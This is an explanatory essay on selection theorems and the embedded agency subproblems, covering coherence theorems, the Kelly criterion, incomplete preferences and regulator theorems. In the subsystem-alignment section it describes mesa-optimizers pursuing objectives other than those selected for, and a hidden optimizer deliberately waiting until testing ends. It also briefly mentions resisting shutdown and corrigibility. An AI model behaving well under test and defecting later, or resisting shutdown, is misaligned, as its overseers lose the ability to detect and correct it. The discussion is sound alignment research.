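# Selection theorems and the embedded agency subproblems

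## What are the embedded agency subproblems, and what is a selection theorem?

Embedded agency is the study of agents that, like people, animals and computers, are physical parts of the world they act on. Most theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that is separate from its environment, receives observations from it, acts on it, and does not appear in its own model of the world. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment), sorted the difficulties of being embedded into four subproblems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

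A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent a selection process favours in a broad class of environments. A selection process keeps some designs and discards others according to performance, as natural selection, neural network training and competition among traders all do. John Wentworth proposed the name and an accompanying research program in September 2021. If selection reliably produces agents of a certain form, researchers might learn how embedded agents work by proving which forms survive, without first working out how an ideal embedded agent should reason.

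### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant draw the contrast with two characters in *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of their 2018 series. One, Alexei, is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only through the screen and controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every possible game in his head and work out what each sequence of presses would do in any of them. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

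Agents like Alexei are dualistic, or Cartesian. The standard mathematical example is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under that mixture. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program with about one in a million, so simpler worlds count for more. AIXI could not be part of any world it reasons about, because those worlds are computable and AIXI is not.

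Emmy is a robot who lives in the world she is trying to change, so she differs from an agent outside its world in four ways. First, she has no clean inputs and outputs. Her action is part of the world, and she takes only one of her options, so there is no function into which she could feed the others. Second, she is smaller than the world and cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it. Third, she can reason about herself and improve herself, so she can also damage her own goals while trying to improve. Fourth, she consists of parts made of the same sort of stuff as everything around her, and some of those parts may start working against the rest.

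Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four complications as separate. Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts. A world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, and then the boundary between her output and the rest of the world becomes unclear again. The four subproblems are based on these complications and overlap in the same way.

### The four subproblems

**Decision theory** concerns what it means for an embedded agent to choose the best action. Its open problems are logical counterfactuals (how to reason about taking action B when you can prove you will take A), worlds that contain copies or reliable predictors of the agent, and logical updatelessness. An agent following updateless decision theory does whatever its earlier self would have committed it to do. Logical updatelessness is the problem of keeping that rule for an agent that cannot foresee every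 possibility or work out everything its beliefs imply.

The standard difficulty is the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) works through in full. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the code of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent picks. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5 I get x, and if I take 10 I get y". If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

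Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose P has a proof. If the agent searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's own logic is strong enough to show this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. Searching longer doesn't prevent this, because a long enough search is what leads the agent to the proof.

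Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. The usual way to evaluate an action is to condition on taking it, but if the agent is certain it won't take the action, this means dividing zero by zero. Making the agent occasionally try each action at random lets it learn from experience, but a random deviation can have different results from a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that was disposed to steal.

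**Embedded world-models** is the problem of fitting a useful model of the world inside something much smaller than the world. Its parts include logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply, and modeling the world at several levels of detail, from atoms up to tables and chairs. They also include ontological crises, in which an agent discovers that its goals refer to things a better model of the world does not contain. Other parts are learning a model that includes the learner and reasoning about how many copies of oneself exist.

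Most of these subproblems involve realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent can represent. Bayesian learning keeps one guarantee without this assumption, and it concerns only prediction. If the agent gives a hypothesis a starting probability π, the agent's total log loss will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than log(1/π), where log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. With AIXI's weights, the agent's total loss exceeds that of a 1,000-bit predictor by at most 1,000 bits, however long it runs. Without realizability, the agent's beliefs can still oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages can be wrong by any amount, and it may misidentify what causes what. The known optimality results for AIXI's *actions* all assume realizability, which an agent smaller than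 its world cannot generally count on.

At least one problem on this list doesn't depend on being embedded. A reader commented on the forum version of *Embedded Agency* that a Cartesian agent could also have an ontological crisis. That seems right, since Alexei might care about something that turns out not to be in the game. So a theorem could settle an item on the list and still have nothing to do with Emmy's situation.

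**Robust delegation** concerns an agent that builds, or becomes, something more capable than itself. The first agent wants its successor to pursue its goals, but it can't check the successor's every step and may not be able to write its goals down. For an embedded agent, building a successor isn't deeply different from growing wiser over time, because its future self is also part of the environment. The open problems are Vingean reflection (trusting a smarter agent without being able to predict its actions), value learning (how the successor can work out the goals of a confused and less capable predecessor) and corrigibility (getting the successor to allow corrections).

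Goodhart's law illustrates this. A measure that tracks what you want tends to stop tracking it once you optimize for the measure. Demski and Garrabrant give an example with a true value y that varies around zero with a variance of 1, and a measurement x that equals y plus 10 or y minus 10, depending on a coin flip. Suppose one option measures 11 and another measures −8. An agent that goes by the measurement picks the first. But true values of 21 or −18 are extremely unlikely, so the first option's true value is almost certainly 1 and the second's is almost certainly 2, which makes the second better despite measuring 19 points lower. An agent that knows how the noise works can correct for it, but the correction is only as good as the agent's model of the noise, so realizability matters here too.

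This form, called regressional, is the mildest of the four that Demski and Garrabrant distinguish. In the extremal form, hard optimization leads to unfamiliar situations where the measure no longer correlates with the goal. In the causal form, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, as with someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial form, an intelligent agent manipulates the measure.

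**Subsystem alignment** is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. Some conflicts come from parts the agent creates on purpose. For example, a subsystem told only to make money may propose plans that do so at the expense of everything else. Other conflicts arise by accident. If you search a rich enough space of programs for one that performs well, you may select a program that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and that objective may differ from the one you were selecting for. Such a program is called an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction but produced people, who want many other things and some of whom use contraception.

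Testing cannot fully remove the danger. Suppose someone needs a program that only ever prints 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can read the code. Among programs of length L that eventually print a 0, the longest wait before the 0 grows with L faster than any computable function (it is a form of the Busy Beaver function). A tester would have to watch a random program of length L for that long to be certain it was safe. Demski and Garrabrant add that the average wait over all programs of that length also outgrows every computable function. A single program among exponentially many can make the average that large, so a typical program might still print a 0 quickly. The worst case still matters, because a hidden optimizer could deliberately wait until testing ends.

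### Wentworth's program

Selection acts on performance, which the theorems describe in terms of policies and regret. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent maps what it has observed to what it does. Regret is how far the agent's performance falls short of the best possible performance on the same task. Suppose one slot machine pays a dollar on 60 percent of pulls and another pays a dollar on 40 percent. Choosing between them at random earns an average of 50 cents a pull, while the best policy earns 60 cents, so the random policy has a regret of 10 cents a pull, or $10 over a hundred pulls. A process that keeps the best performers keeps policies with low regret, whatever mechanism produces them. Performance is harder to score for embedded agents. In the security guard's case, the theft looks good or bad depending on whether one scores the single action or the whole policy.

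John Wentworth, who posts under the name johnswentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, starts from a question that sounds like a programmer's: what is the type signature of an agent? In programming, a type signature records what kind of thing a function takes in and what kind of thing it gives back. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" share a signature, number in and number out, though they do different things. For an agent, Wentworth splits the question in three:

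- **Representation:** what are the agent's high-level components, and what sort of data structure can stand for each?
- **Interfaces:** what are the inputs and outputs between the components, and between the agent and its environment?
- **Embedding:** how does that abstract description relate to the low-level physical system that implements the agent?

*Understanding Selection Theorems*, a 2022 introduction to Wentworth's idea, illustrates the three subproblems with cleaning robots. One robot prefers a polished floor until it has applied the polish, then prefers an unpolished one, so it spends the day applying and removing polish. In a comment, Wentworth attributed this to a fault in representation. A sound robot might assign a number to every state of the room and act to increase it, but the stuck robot's goal can't be expressed that way. The same robot also assumes that its camera shows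 the room it is in, so a photograph of another room fools it, which is a fault in how its model corresponds to the world. Another robot has a bad interface. It outputs its decisions as English sentences, so it stands beside the mop repeating "pick up mop" without picking it up.

A researcher who discards bad prototypes and keeps good ones is running a selection process. A selection theorem would state in general terms which type signatures survive such a process. Wentworth wants these theorems to answer many questions about agents. Does the agent have a model of the world, what data structure could hold it, and which physical things do its variables refer to? Does it have goals, and are they about the world itself or about things in its model? Does it search for good actions inside the model, or by trial and error in the world? He also suggests starting from observed regularities and trying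 to prove them. For example, animals that stay fixed in one place usually don't develop brains, and a theorem might explain why.

Wentworth's worked example is the family of coherence theorems, which imply that any non-dominated strategy (one that no other strategy matches in every case and beats in some) is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. He observes that a selection theorem typically assumes some parts of the signature, often implicitly, and derives others. In his analysis, the coherence theorems derive the representation, which is a utility function and a probability distribution, and assume most of the rest. They assume a menu of bets with outcomes specified in advance, and an agent that interacts with its environment only by accepting or refusing those bets. They link the representation to the physical agent only through behaviour, in that the agent acts as if it had a utility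 function, whatever is inside it. Wentworth says that neither the assumptions nor the resulting signature quite fit real agents.

He counts a result as a selection theorem even if it never mentions selection. It can describe what the best strategies look like and leave the reader to infer that a selection process will tend to find them. That inference deserves more suspicion than the theorems themselves, because a selection process may be unable to reach the best strategy. His follow-up, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (johnswentworth, 2021), makes the same point about evolution, which can't reach an excellent design if every neighbouring design is poor. He therefore expects the key results to concern optima that are broad, meaning that small changes to the design do little harm, and robust, meaning that small changes to the environment do little harm.

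Wentworth expects most selection theorems to determine only one aspect of an agent's type signature, and hopes that the core ideas will eventually merge into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency". Readers of his post were enthusiastic but had reservations. One commenter, DragonGod, doubted that "agent" was the right category, since a large language model that has only been pretrained is a powerful product of optimization but doesn't look much like an agent. Another, Thomas Kwa, wrote about two years later that he had seen little follow-up research.

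### Where the two programs meet

Wentworth connects selection theorems to embedded agency in his opening paragraphs, where he asks how goals, models and whole agents "embed in their low-level world" and links the word "embed" to Demski and Garrabrant's first post. In the comments he says he expects selection theorems relevant to embedding, which would let researchers study human values through brain structure as well as behaviour.

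Wentworth also takes up Garrabrant's question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The wiki page *Agent structure problem* traces the idea, within this field, to a short post by Garrabrant from 2019. A system could behave like a planner on every test and still contain no planning. This matters because, according to the companion page *Behavior versus structure*, agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others unless the system also has agent-like structure. Wentworth narrows the question to evolved agents. He believes the answer is yes for large ones in sufficiently complex environments, but offers only possible routes to a proof. Others have since worked on when selection produces an optimizer inside the system it selects.

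A third idea borrowed from Garrabrant is the formula (A → B) → A. Here A stands for actions and B for outcomes, so A → B is the agent's model of which outcome follows from which action, and the whole formula describes something that takes in such a model and returns an action. These arrows are not built into physics, but Wentworth conjectures that for some chunks of the world, nearly all the information about the chunk that reaches distant places fits into a high-level description with this signature. He expects to find theorems about this sort of embedding.

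Emmy's complaint was that the world gives her no function from actions to outcomes. The formula (A → B) → A puts that function in her head. But in the five-and-ten problem, the agent that took the $5 also had such a function in its head, "5 gives 5, 10 gives 0", and it chose badly because the function was wrong. A proof that selection favours agents of this form would not by itself show where a good A → B comes from.

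The two programs also mean somewhat different things by embedding. Wentworth uses it for the relation between a description of an agent and the hardware that realizes it, while Demski and Garrabrant use it for a situation the agent is in. One could state exactly how a chess program on a chip stores its evaluation of a position in memory. But the program plays its game much as Alexei does, through fixed channels for receiving and making moves, so answering Wentworth's third question for it would not make Emmy's situation any less confusing.

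Demski and Garrabrant also have two reservations about selection itself. They grant in a footnote that evolution built human brains by brute-force search, without understanding any of this, but they treat that more as a warning than a method because massive search tends to produce misaligned inner optimizers. Their second reservation is about the point of view. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had earlier defined the intelligence of an embedded agent through a designer who looks at the world from outside and selects an agent to put into it. Demski and Garrabrant reply that embedded agents "don't have the luxury of stepping outside of the universe". A selection theorem takes much the same outside view, since it compares designs by how each would do when placed in an environment. It remains in dispute whether this changes the question from how an agent should reason to what a process yields.

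Two tests follow for any particular theorem. The first is whether it still holds for an agent like Emmy, when the environment contains copies or predictors of the agent, the true world lies outside the agent's hypotheses, the agent can rewrite itself, or its parts can have aims of their own. The second is whether the theorem derives what the subproblem requires us to explain or assumes it. The coherence theorems do badly on both tests for the subproblem of decision theory. They apply only to an agent whose only contact with the world is a list of bets, which plays the same role as Alexei's controller. They also take as given, in the terms of each bet, how outcomes depend on actions, but the subproblem is to explain what that dependence is when the agent and its choice are both part of the world. A theorem can also pass the first test and fail the second if it allows for copies of the agent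 in the environment but stipulates what would follow from each possible action.

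## How do the classical theorems get from performance to the form of an agent?

The classical results move from performance to form in three steps:

1. A theorem shows that if a strategy lacks some form F, another available strategy dominates it.
2. The selection process can find the better strategy, and keeps it.
3. The agents that come out of the process therefore have form F, at least approximately.

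Only the first step is mathematics. The second is a claim about evolution, or a training run, or a market.

In the comments on Wentworth's program post, Adam Shimi announced an analysis of how people can prove, apply and attack such arguments. He separates a selection mechanism, such as natural selection, from a selection criterion, such as the requirement that nobody can make the agent lose money for certain. The classical theorems rely on criteria. Shimi thinks this is because people tend to prove them backwards, starting from the form they want and looking for a criterion that only agents of that form can meet. The proof may be valid, but this approach risks building the conclusion into the criterion.

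A critic can therefore accept the theorem and deny that any real process applies its criterion. They can also question whether the environment contains the situations the theorem assumes. A theorem about bets, for example, only helps if somebody actually offers the bet that would expose the agent's fault. The more such situations a theorem assumes, the easier it is to prove and the harder it is to apply. Deciding what form F amounts to in a bacterium or a neural network also takes work. Shimi thinks most applications go wrong there, and he admits that he has no method for checking it.

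### Coherence theorems

Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to anchovy, mushroom to pepperoni, and anchovy to mushroom, and will pay 10 cents to swap any pizza for one it prefers. It starts with anchovy. A trader sells it pepperoni, then mushroom, then anchovy again, leaving it with the pizza it started with and 30 cents less than if it had refused every swap. This is a money pump, and Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) treats it as the easiest introduction to the coherence theorems. If an agent's preferences don't run in a circle, and for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent, one can number the options from worst to best, and those numbers are a utility function.

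Probabilities enter the argument when the agent doesn't know which case it is in. Suppose it must choose a plan before learning whether it will rain. Plan A pays $4 if it rains and nothing otherwise, plan B pays $4 if it doesn't rain and nothing otherwise, and plan C pays $1 either way. Choosing between A and B by a fair coin toss pays $2 on average whether or not it rains, so it dominates C. C also never has the highest expected payoff, because whatever the chance of rain, either A or B has an expected payoff of at least $2.

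If we add plan D, which pays $3 either way, no plan dominates it, and it is the best plan whenever the chance of rain is between 25 and 75 percent. The complete class theorem generalizes this. A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every case a positive probability.

So an agent that picks D acts as if it had a belief about the rain, even if it is a machine that can only pick D. Wentworth's entry under "embedding" for the coherence theorems contains only this behavioural equivalence and the assumed list of bets.

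The betting example assumes that the weather doesn't depend on the plan. If somebody predicted the agent's choice and seeded the clouds accordingly, the payoffs above would no longer determine which plan is best. Leonard Savage's version of the theorem, which derives both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences, defines actions as functions from states to consequences. It also assumes that for any two actions there is a third that has the same consequences as one of them in some states and as the other in the rest. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Wentworth's post, objected that humans don't work like that, because our psychology limits which actions we consider.

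Even the pizza example needs a further assumption. An observer could describe the agent as enjoying swapping pizzas or handing over dimes, in which case it hasn't lost anything it cares about. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same comments that coherence arguments alone are not enough. He would add an assumption, such as that there is a resource, like money, that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Losing 30 cents for nothing is then a mistake.

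A trader's money fits this description quite well, but it is much less clear what would play the same role for a bacterium or a trained network. Wentworth has suggested that Alexander Turner's theorems on power-seeking, which show that the best strategies for most goals share certain actions, might lead to a substitute for money where there is none. He blames the hidden assumptions for most of the classical theorems' poor fit to real agents, especially humans. Replying to a reader of his follow-up on which theorems to expect, he said he wants to know in what sense the bacterium *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximizer and a rock doesn't.

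### The Kelly criterion

The Kelly criterion concerns an agent that makes a long series of independent bets and can stake any part of its wealth on each. Suppose every bet pays even money and the agent has a 60 percent chance of winning. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth, a win multiplies the wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Wealth after many bets is a product of such factors, so its logarithm is a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average growth of log wealth per bet approaches

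0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is largest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. An agent that stakes 20 percent of its wealth each time gets log growth of about 0.020 a bet, or roughly 2 percent. Here is what happens to $100 over a hundred bets at different stakes:

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Median final wealth | Expected final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | $450 | $724 |
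| 20% | 0.020 | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | −0.002 | $78 | about $220,000 |
| 100% | none (ruin at the first loss) | $0 | about $8.3 billion |

Staking everything maximizes expected wealth, but all of that $8.3 billion comes from the case where the agent wins a hundred times in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 15 sextillion. As the number of bets grows, the probability of ruin approaches 1. Staking 40 percent also goes badly, even though every bet is in the agent's favour.

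An agent that maximizes expected log wealth at each bet has, with probability 1, the highest long-run growth rate. So if people bet in many different ways for long enough, the ones who bet like this will end up with nearly all the money. Wentworth finds the result especially interesting because it is only about selection. It gives no reason why anyone *should* care about the logarithm of their wealth.

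The theorem is correct, but whether selection finds the Kelly strategy depends on how long the process runs before wealth is compared. Suppose a thousand people start with $100 each and stake everything they have on each of ten independent bets. About six of them will avoid ruin, with $102,400 each, and the expected total for the group is about $619,000. If they each stake 20 percent of their money every time instead, the expected total is about $148,000. A process that compared the two strategies by total wealth after ten rounds would therefore keep the one that stakes everything.

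Wentworth's entry for the embedding is the same as for coherence. The agent interacts with its environment only through the bets, and it counts as a maximizer of log wealth because it behaves like one. But here the bets must also be independent, so the agent's earlier bets can't change its later odds. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a large trader who moves the market or a gambler whom the casino learns to recognize.

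### Systems with internal state

A financial market generally has no utility function, even though it looks like the perfect case for a coherence theorem because it is very hard to take money from one for free. Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent. *Why Subagents?* attributes it to the market's internal state. The distribution of wealth among the traders affects what the market will do next, and this distribution can differ between two markets with identical prices.

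Wentworth illustrates internal state with a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The apparent inconsistency disappears if "New York" is split into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". The traveller can't move directly between these states, so has no preference between them. Internal state can therefore produce incomplete preferences, in which the agent neither ranks two options nor is indifferent between them.

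A committee can behave this way without anyone being able to pump it. Suppose one member wants pepperoni on the pizza, another wants mushrooms, and either can veto a change. They won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, but they will swap plain cheese for either, and either for a pizza with both. Wentworth's theorem is that with finitely many options, any preferences that don't go in a circle match those of some committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to a change.

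To prove it, he places the options in a space with several dimensions, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. Each axis is one member's utility. The pizza example needs two axes, with cheese at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both toppings at (1, 1).

Some markets do have a representative agent. Suppose two Kelly bettors have equal wealth, but one gives an event a 60 percent chance and the other gives it 40 percent. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens will trade at 50 cents. If it happens, the optimist's wealth grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and the pessimist's shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so they now hold 60 and 40 percent of the money. A single Bayesian who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts would update to the same weights. Wentworth notes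 that this holds generally for markets of Kelly bettors.

The committee theorem uses the same embedding as before, with bets as the interface and behaviour as the only link to the hardware. It shows that a suitable committee exists mathematically, but not that its members are physical parts of the system, which is what subsystem alignment is about. In a market they are, because the members are the actual traders. Wentworth expects that the same is roughly true of people, and that a full brain scan would more likely reveal several negotiating optimizers than a single one. The theorem also doesn't cover uncertainty. Wentworth left the version with probabilities as an open problem in 2019 and still listed it as a conjecture in 2021.

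### Must an agent have complete preferences?

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which the philosopher Elliott Thornley published under the name EJT, disputes the first step of the argument. AI safety writers had often cited theorems as proof that an agent must act as an expected utility maximizer or risk pursuing dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems and found that none of them has this conclusion.

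The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. An agent's preferences over lotteries fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is the same.
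- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

None of this involves dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem uses domination, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley challenges the completeness axiom. An agent can violate it even though it has to do something when offered two things. In his example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, and still prefer neither after you add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg once the dollar was added.

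One money pump is aimed at such gaps. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−. It could swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up a dollar worse off. But its preferences don't force it to make these trades, and it can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it keeps the album. Thornley argues that this rule blocks every money pump for Completeness. The rule also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

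He adds that the other axioms are also affected. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money pumps for all four axioms, but those for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the title was plainly wrong and that Thornley needed a more compelling case against Completeness. The complaint about the title is partly a dispute over what counts as a coherence theorem. Many theorems show that an agent that avoids a certain mistake can be described in a certain way. But the three-step argument needs a theorem showing that an agent that avoids dominated strategies maximizes expected utility, and Thornley seems right that the theorems on his list don't show this without assuming Completeness.

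Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more substantial answer in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by which time Wentworth had changed his mind about committees. They argue that a system with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to filling the gaps in those preferences.

Their example has John and David choosing a pizza together. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are worth 2, 3 and 1 to John, and 1, 2 and 3 to David. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose half the time they hold mushroom and somebody offers them anchovy, and the other half they hold anchovy and somebody offers them pepperoni. With vetoes they never trade, and their expected utilities are 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If they sign a contract to accept both trades, John's expected utility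 rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

The contract can fail if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose 20 percent of offers are anchovy for mushroom and 80 percent are pepperoni for anchovy. Accepting both would then lower David's expected utility from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. If David gives up his veto with a probability of one quarter, they get anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. John's expected utility rises from 1.2 to 1.4 and David's from 2.6 to 2.8.

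They conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable. Whenever a system prefers B to A but has no settled preference between either of them and a third option C, it can gain by filling in the missing preferences at random. Once no such triple remains, its preferences fit a utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell also list problems with their argument. It requires John and David to have similar beliefs about which offers are coming. It also assumes that they are short-sighted when they trade, accepting only immediate improvements, but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this combination can make sense if evolution or gradient descent shapes the preferences beforehand. The selection process then supplies the foresight, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that this process finds the better strategy.

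In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the post considered only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule" under which the agent turns down anything ranked below what it has. An agent that compares whole plans could plan to accept both trades and still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports this objection with theorems meant to show that agents with incomplete preferences needn't play dominated strategies. The usual worry about such agents is trammelling, in which an agent's past choices gradually restrict it until it acts as if its preferences were complete. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* thought the proposal just moved all of the trammelling to the start.

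It is hard to say who is right from behaviour alone, because an agent that keeps its preferential gaps but follows a good plan can make exactly the same trades as one that has filled its gaps. We therefore can't use a theorem that links its utility function to the agent only through behaviour to distinguish the two agents by those trades. The difference matters to Thornley because he hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

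*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) returns to the question of what selection favors. One speaker, J, says that competition tends to make systems in control of valuable resources hard to pump, but that no comparable pressure stops them from being path-dependent. The other, N, replies that path-dependent systems pass up gains. Both describe real disadvantages, but being pumpable is the larger one. A rival can drain an agent that falls for money pumps, perhaps very quickly. An agent that only misses some good trades can carry on until a competitor that takes those trades outgrows it, which may never happen in a protected niche. So selection against pumpable agents looks like a much safer assumption than selection for complete preferences.

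### From acting like a model to containing one

None of the betting theorems covers the agent's internal structure. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed to have a theorem that did, in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System".

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) explains the proof with a thermostat. The system S is the random outside temperature, the regulator R is the thermostat's response to it, and the outcome Z is the room temperature, which depends on both. A good regulator must minimize the entropy of Z, which measures how spread out the outcomes are, and avoid unnecessary randomness.

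Suppose S has three equally likely states. In one of them, the regulator tosses a coin between a response that leads to outcome z1 and one that leads to z3. In the other two, it always gets z1. Then z1 has probability 5/6 and z3 has probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always gets z1 in all three states, the entropy falls to zero. Shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one lowers entropy, so an optimal regulator never lets the outcome vary within a single state of the system. If two responses lead to the same outcome, a coin toss between them doesn't change the entropy, but Conant and Ashby rule it out as needless complexity. Each state of the system then gets exactly one response, which makes R a function of S.

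This is all the theorem proves, and it has little to do with models. If a heating system has one setting that keeps the room at 20°C whatever the weather, a thermostat stuck on that setting is a perfect regulator by this definition. Its response is a constant function of the outside temperature, so looking at the thermostat tells you nothing about the weather. A thermostat that reliably heats the room to 350°F also scores well, because the criterion is low entropy rather than success.

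In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. The original proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly. Wentworth instead gives it an observation X that may be incomplete, and changes its goal from low entropy to high expected utility. Two observations that give the same probabilities for the system's state pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to them in the same way. It therefore behaves as if it computed the probability of each state given X and then discarded X. This result is better than the original, but it still describes only the regulator's behaviour.

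Wentworth wasn't sure the result also held for entropy, which he thought was "more like an embedded agency problem". *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) takes up this remark. When maximizing expected utility, one can choose the best response to each observation separately. When minimizing entropy, the best response to one observation depends on the responses to the others. For example, the thermostat should aim for the same temperature on hot days as it produces on cold days, whether that is 20 degrees or 25. This is a little like the security guard from the discussion of decision theory, whose whole policy mattered to the employer. But here the responses interact only because of how we score the thermostat, and nothing in the room predicts or copies it.

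To get a model inside the regulator, Wentworth splits the information into two parts. The regulator sees X, stores something about it in a memory M, and later sees a second input Y, which determines what kind of decision it faces. Only then does it respond, using M and Y. This is the Gooder Regulator theorem, and it has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to store some of it.
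- Storage is costly, so M holds as little information as possible without hurting performance.
- Y is varied enough that whenever two observations lead to different probabilities for S, at least one value of Y calls for different decisions.

Suppose X is one of four weather reports. Two imply a 20 percent chance of rain, one implies 60 percent and one 70 percent. Later somebody offers the regulator a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price it can't know in advance. If the price is 65 cents, the regulator should buy after the 70 percent report and refuse after the 60 percent report, so M must distinguish those two reports. If the price is 40 cents, the regulator should refuse after either 20 percent report and buy after the others. The two 20 percent reports lead to the same choice at every price, so the smallest sufficient memory merges them. M ends up with three states, one for each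 possible probability of rain. In Wentworth's terms, M is isomorphic to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities for S given X.

If the ticket always costs 50 cents, M needs only two states, "buy" and "don't buy", and the regulator no longer stores the chance of rain. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* similarly notes that a regulator can maximize expected utility by modelling the utility alone. The rich world model in the Gooder Regulator theorem comes from the variety of decisions the regulator faces, so an agent with a narrow task may not need one.

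Under "embedding", Wentworth claims more for this theorem than for the betting theorems. He assumes that the agent's parts follow the causal diagram, in which X affects M, and M and Y affect the response. The theorem then justifies calling one of those parts a model. Shimi classes even this as a behavioural result, a requirement that the agent be able to remember everything relevant. On either reading, someone has to find the memory and decide where the regulator ends and the system begins before the theorem applies. The regulator isn't part of S, so M never has to represent the regulator.

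The result also depends on the agent's memory being limited. An agent with memory to spare could keep the full weather report, decide after learning the price, and do just as well without ever storing the posterior separately. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth calls this memory bottleneck "somewhat-artificial" and observes that the theorem uses it in place of an explicit selection process. More recent theorems about world models drop the bottleneck and start from how well an agent performs across many tasks or environments.

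## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model. He thought the world is its own best model and that a machine can do well just by sensing and reacting. Machine learning still has a version of this dispute. Model-based agents learn to predict what their actions will do and use those predictions to plan, while model-free agents learn directly which actions work.

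Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that even a model-free agent must learn a model if it becomes capable enough. They prove that when an agent does well at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can use its choices to work out approximately how its world responds to its actions. Unlike the Gooder Regulator theorem, this result doesn't require scarce memory or optimal decisions.

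### Goals and failure rates

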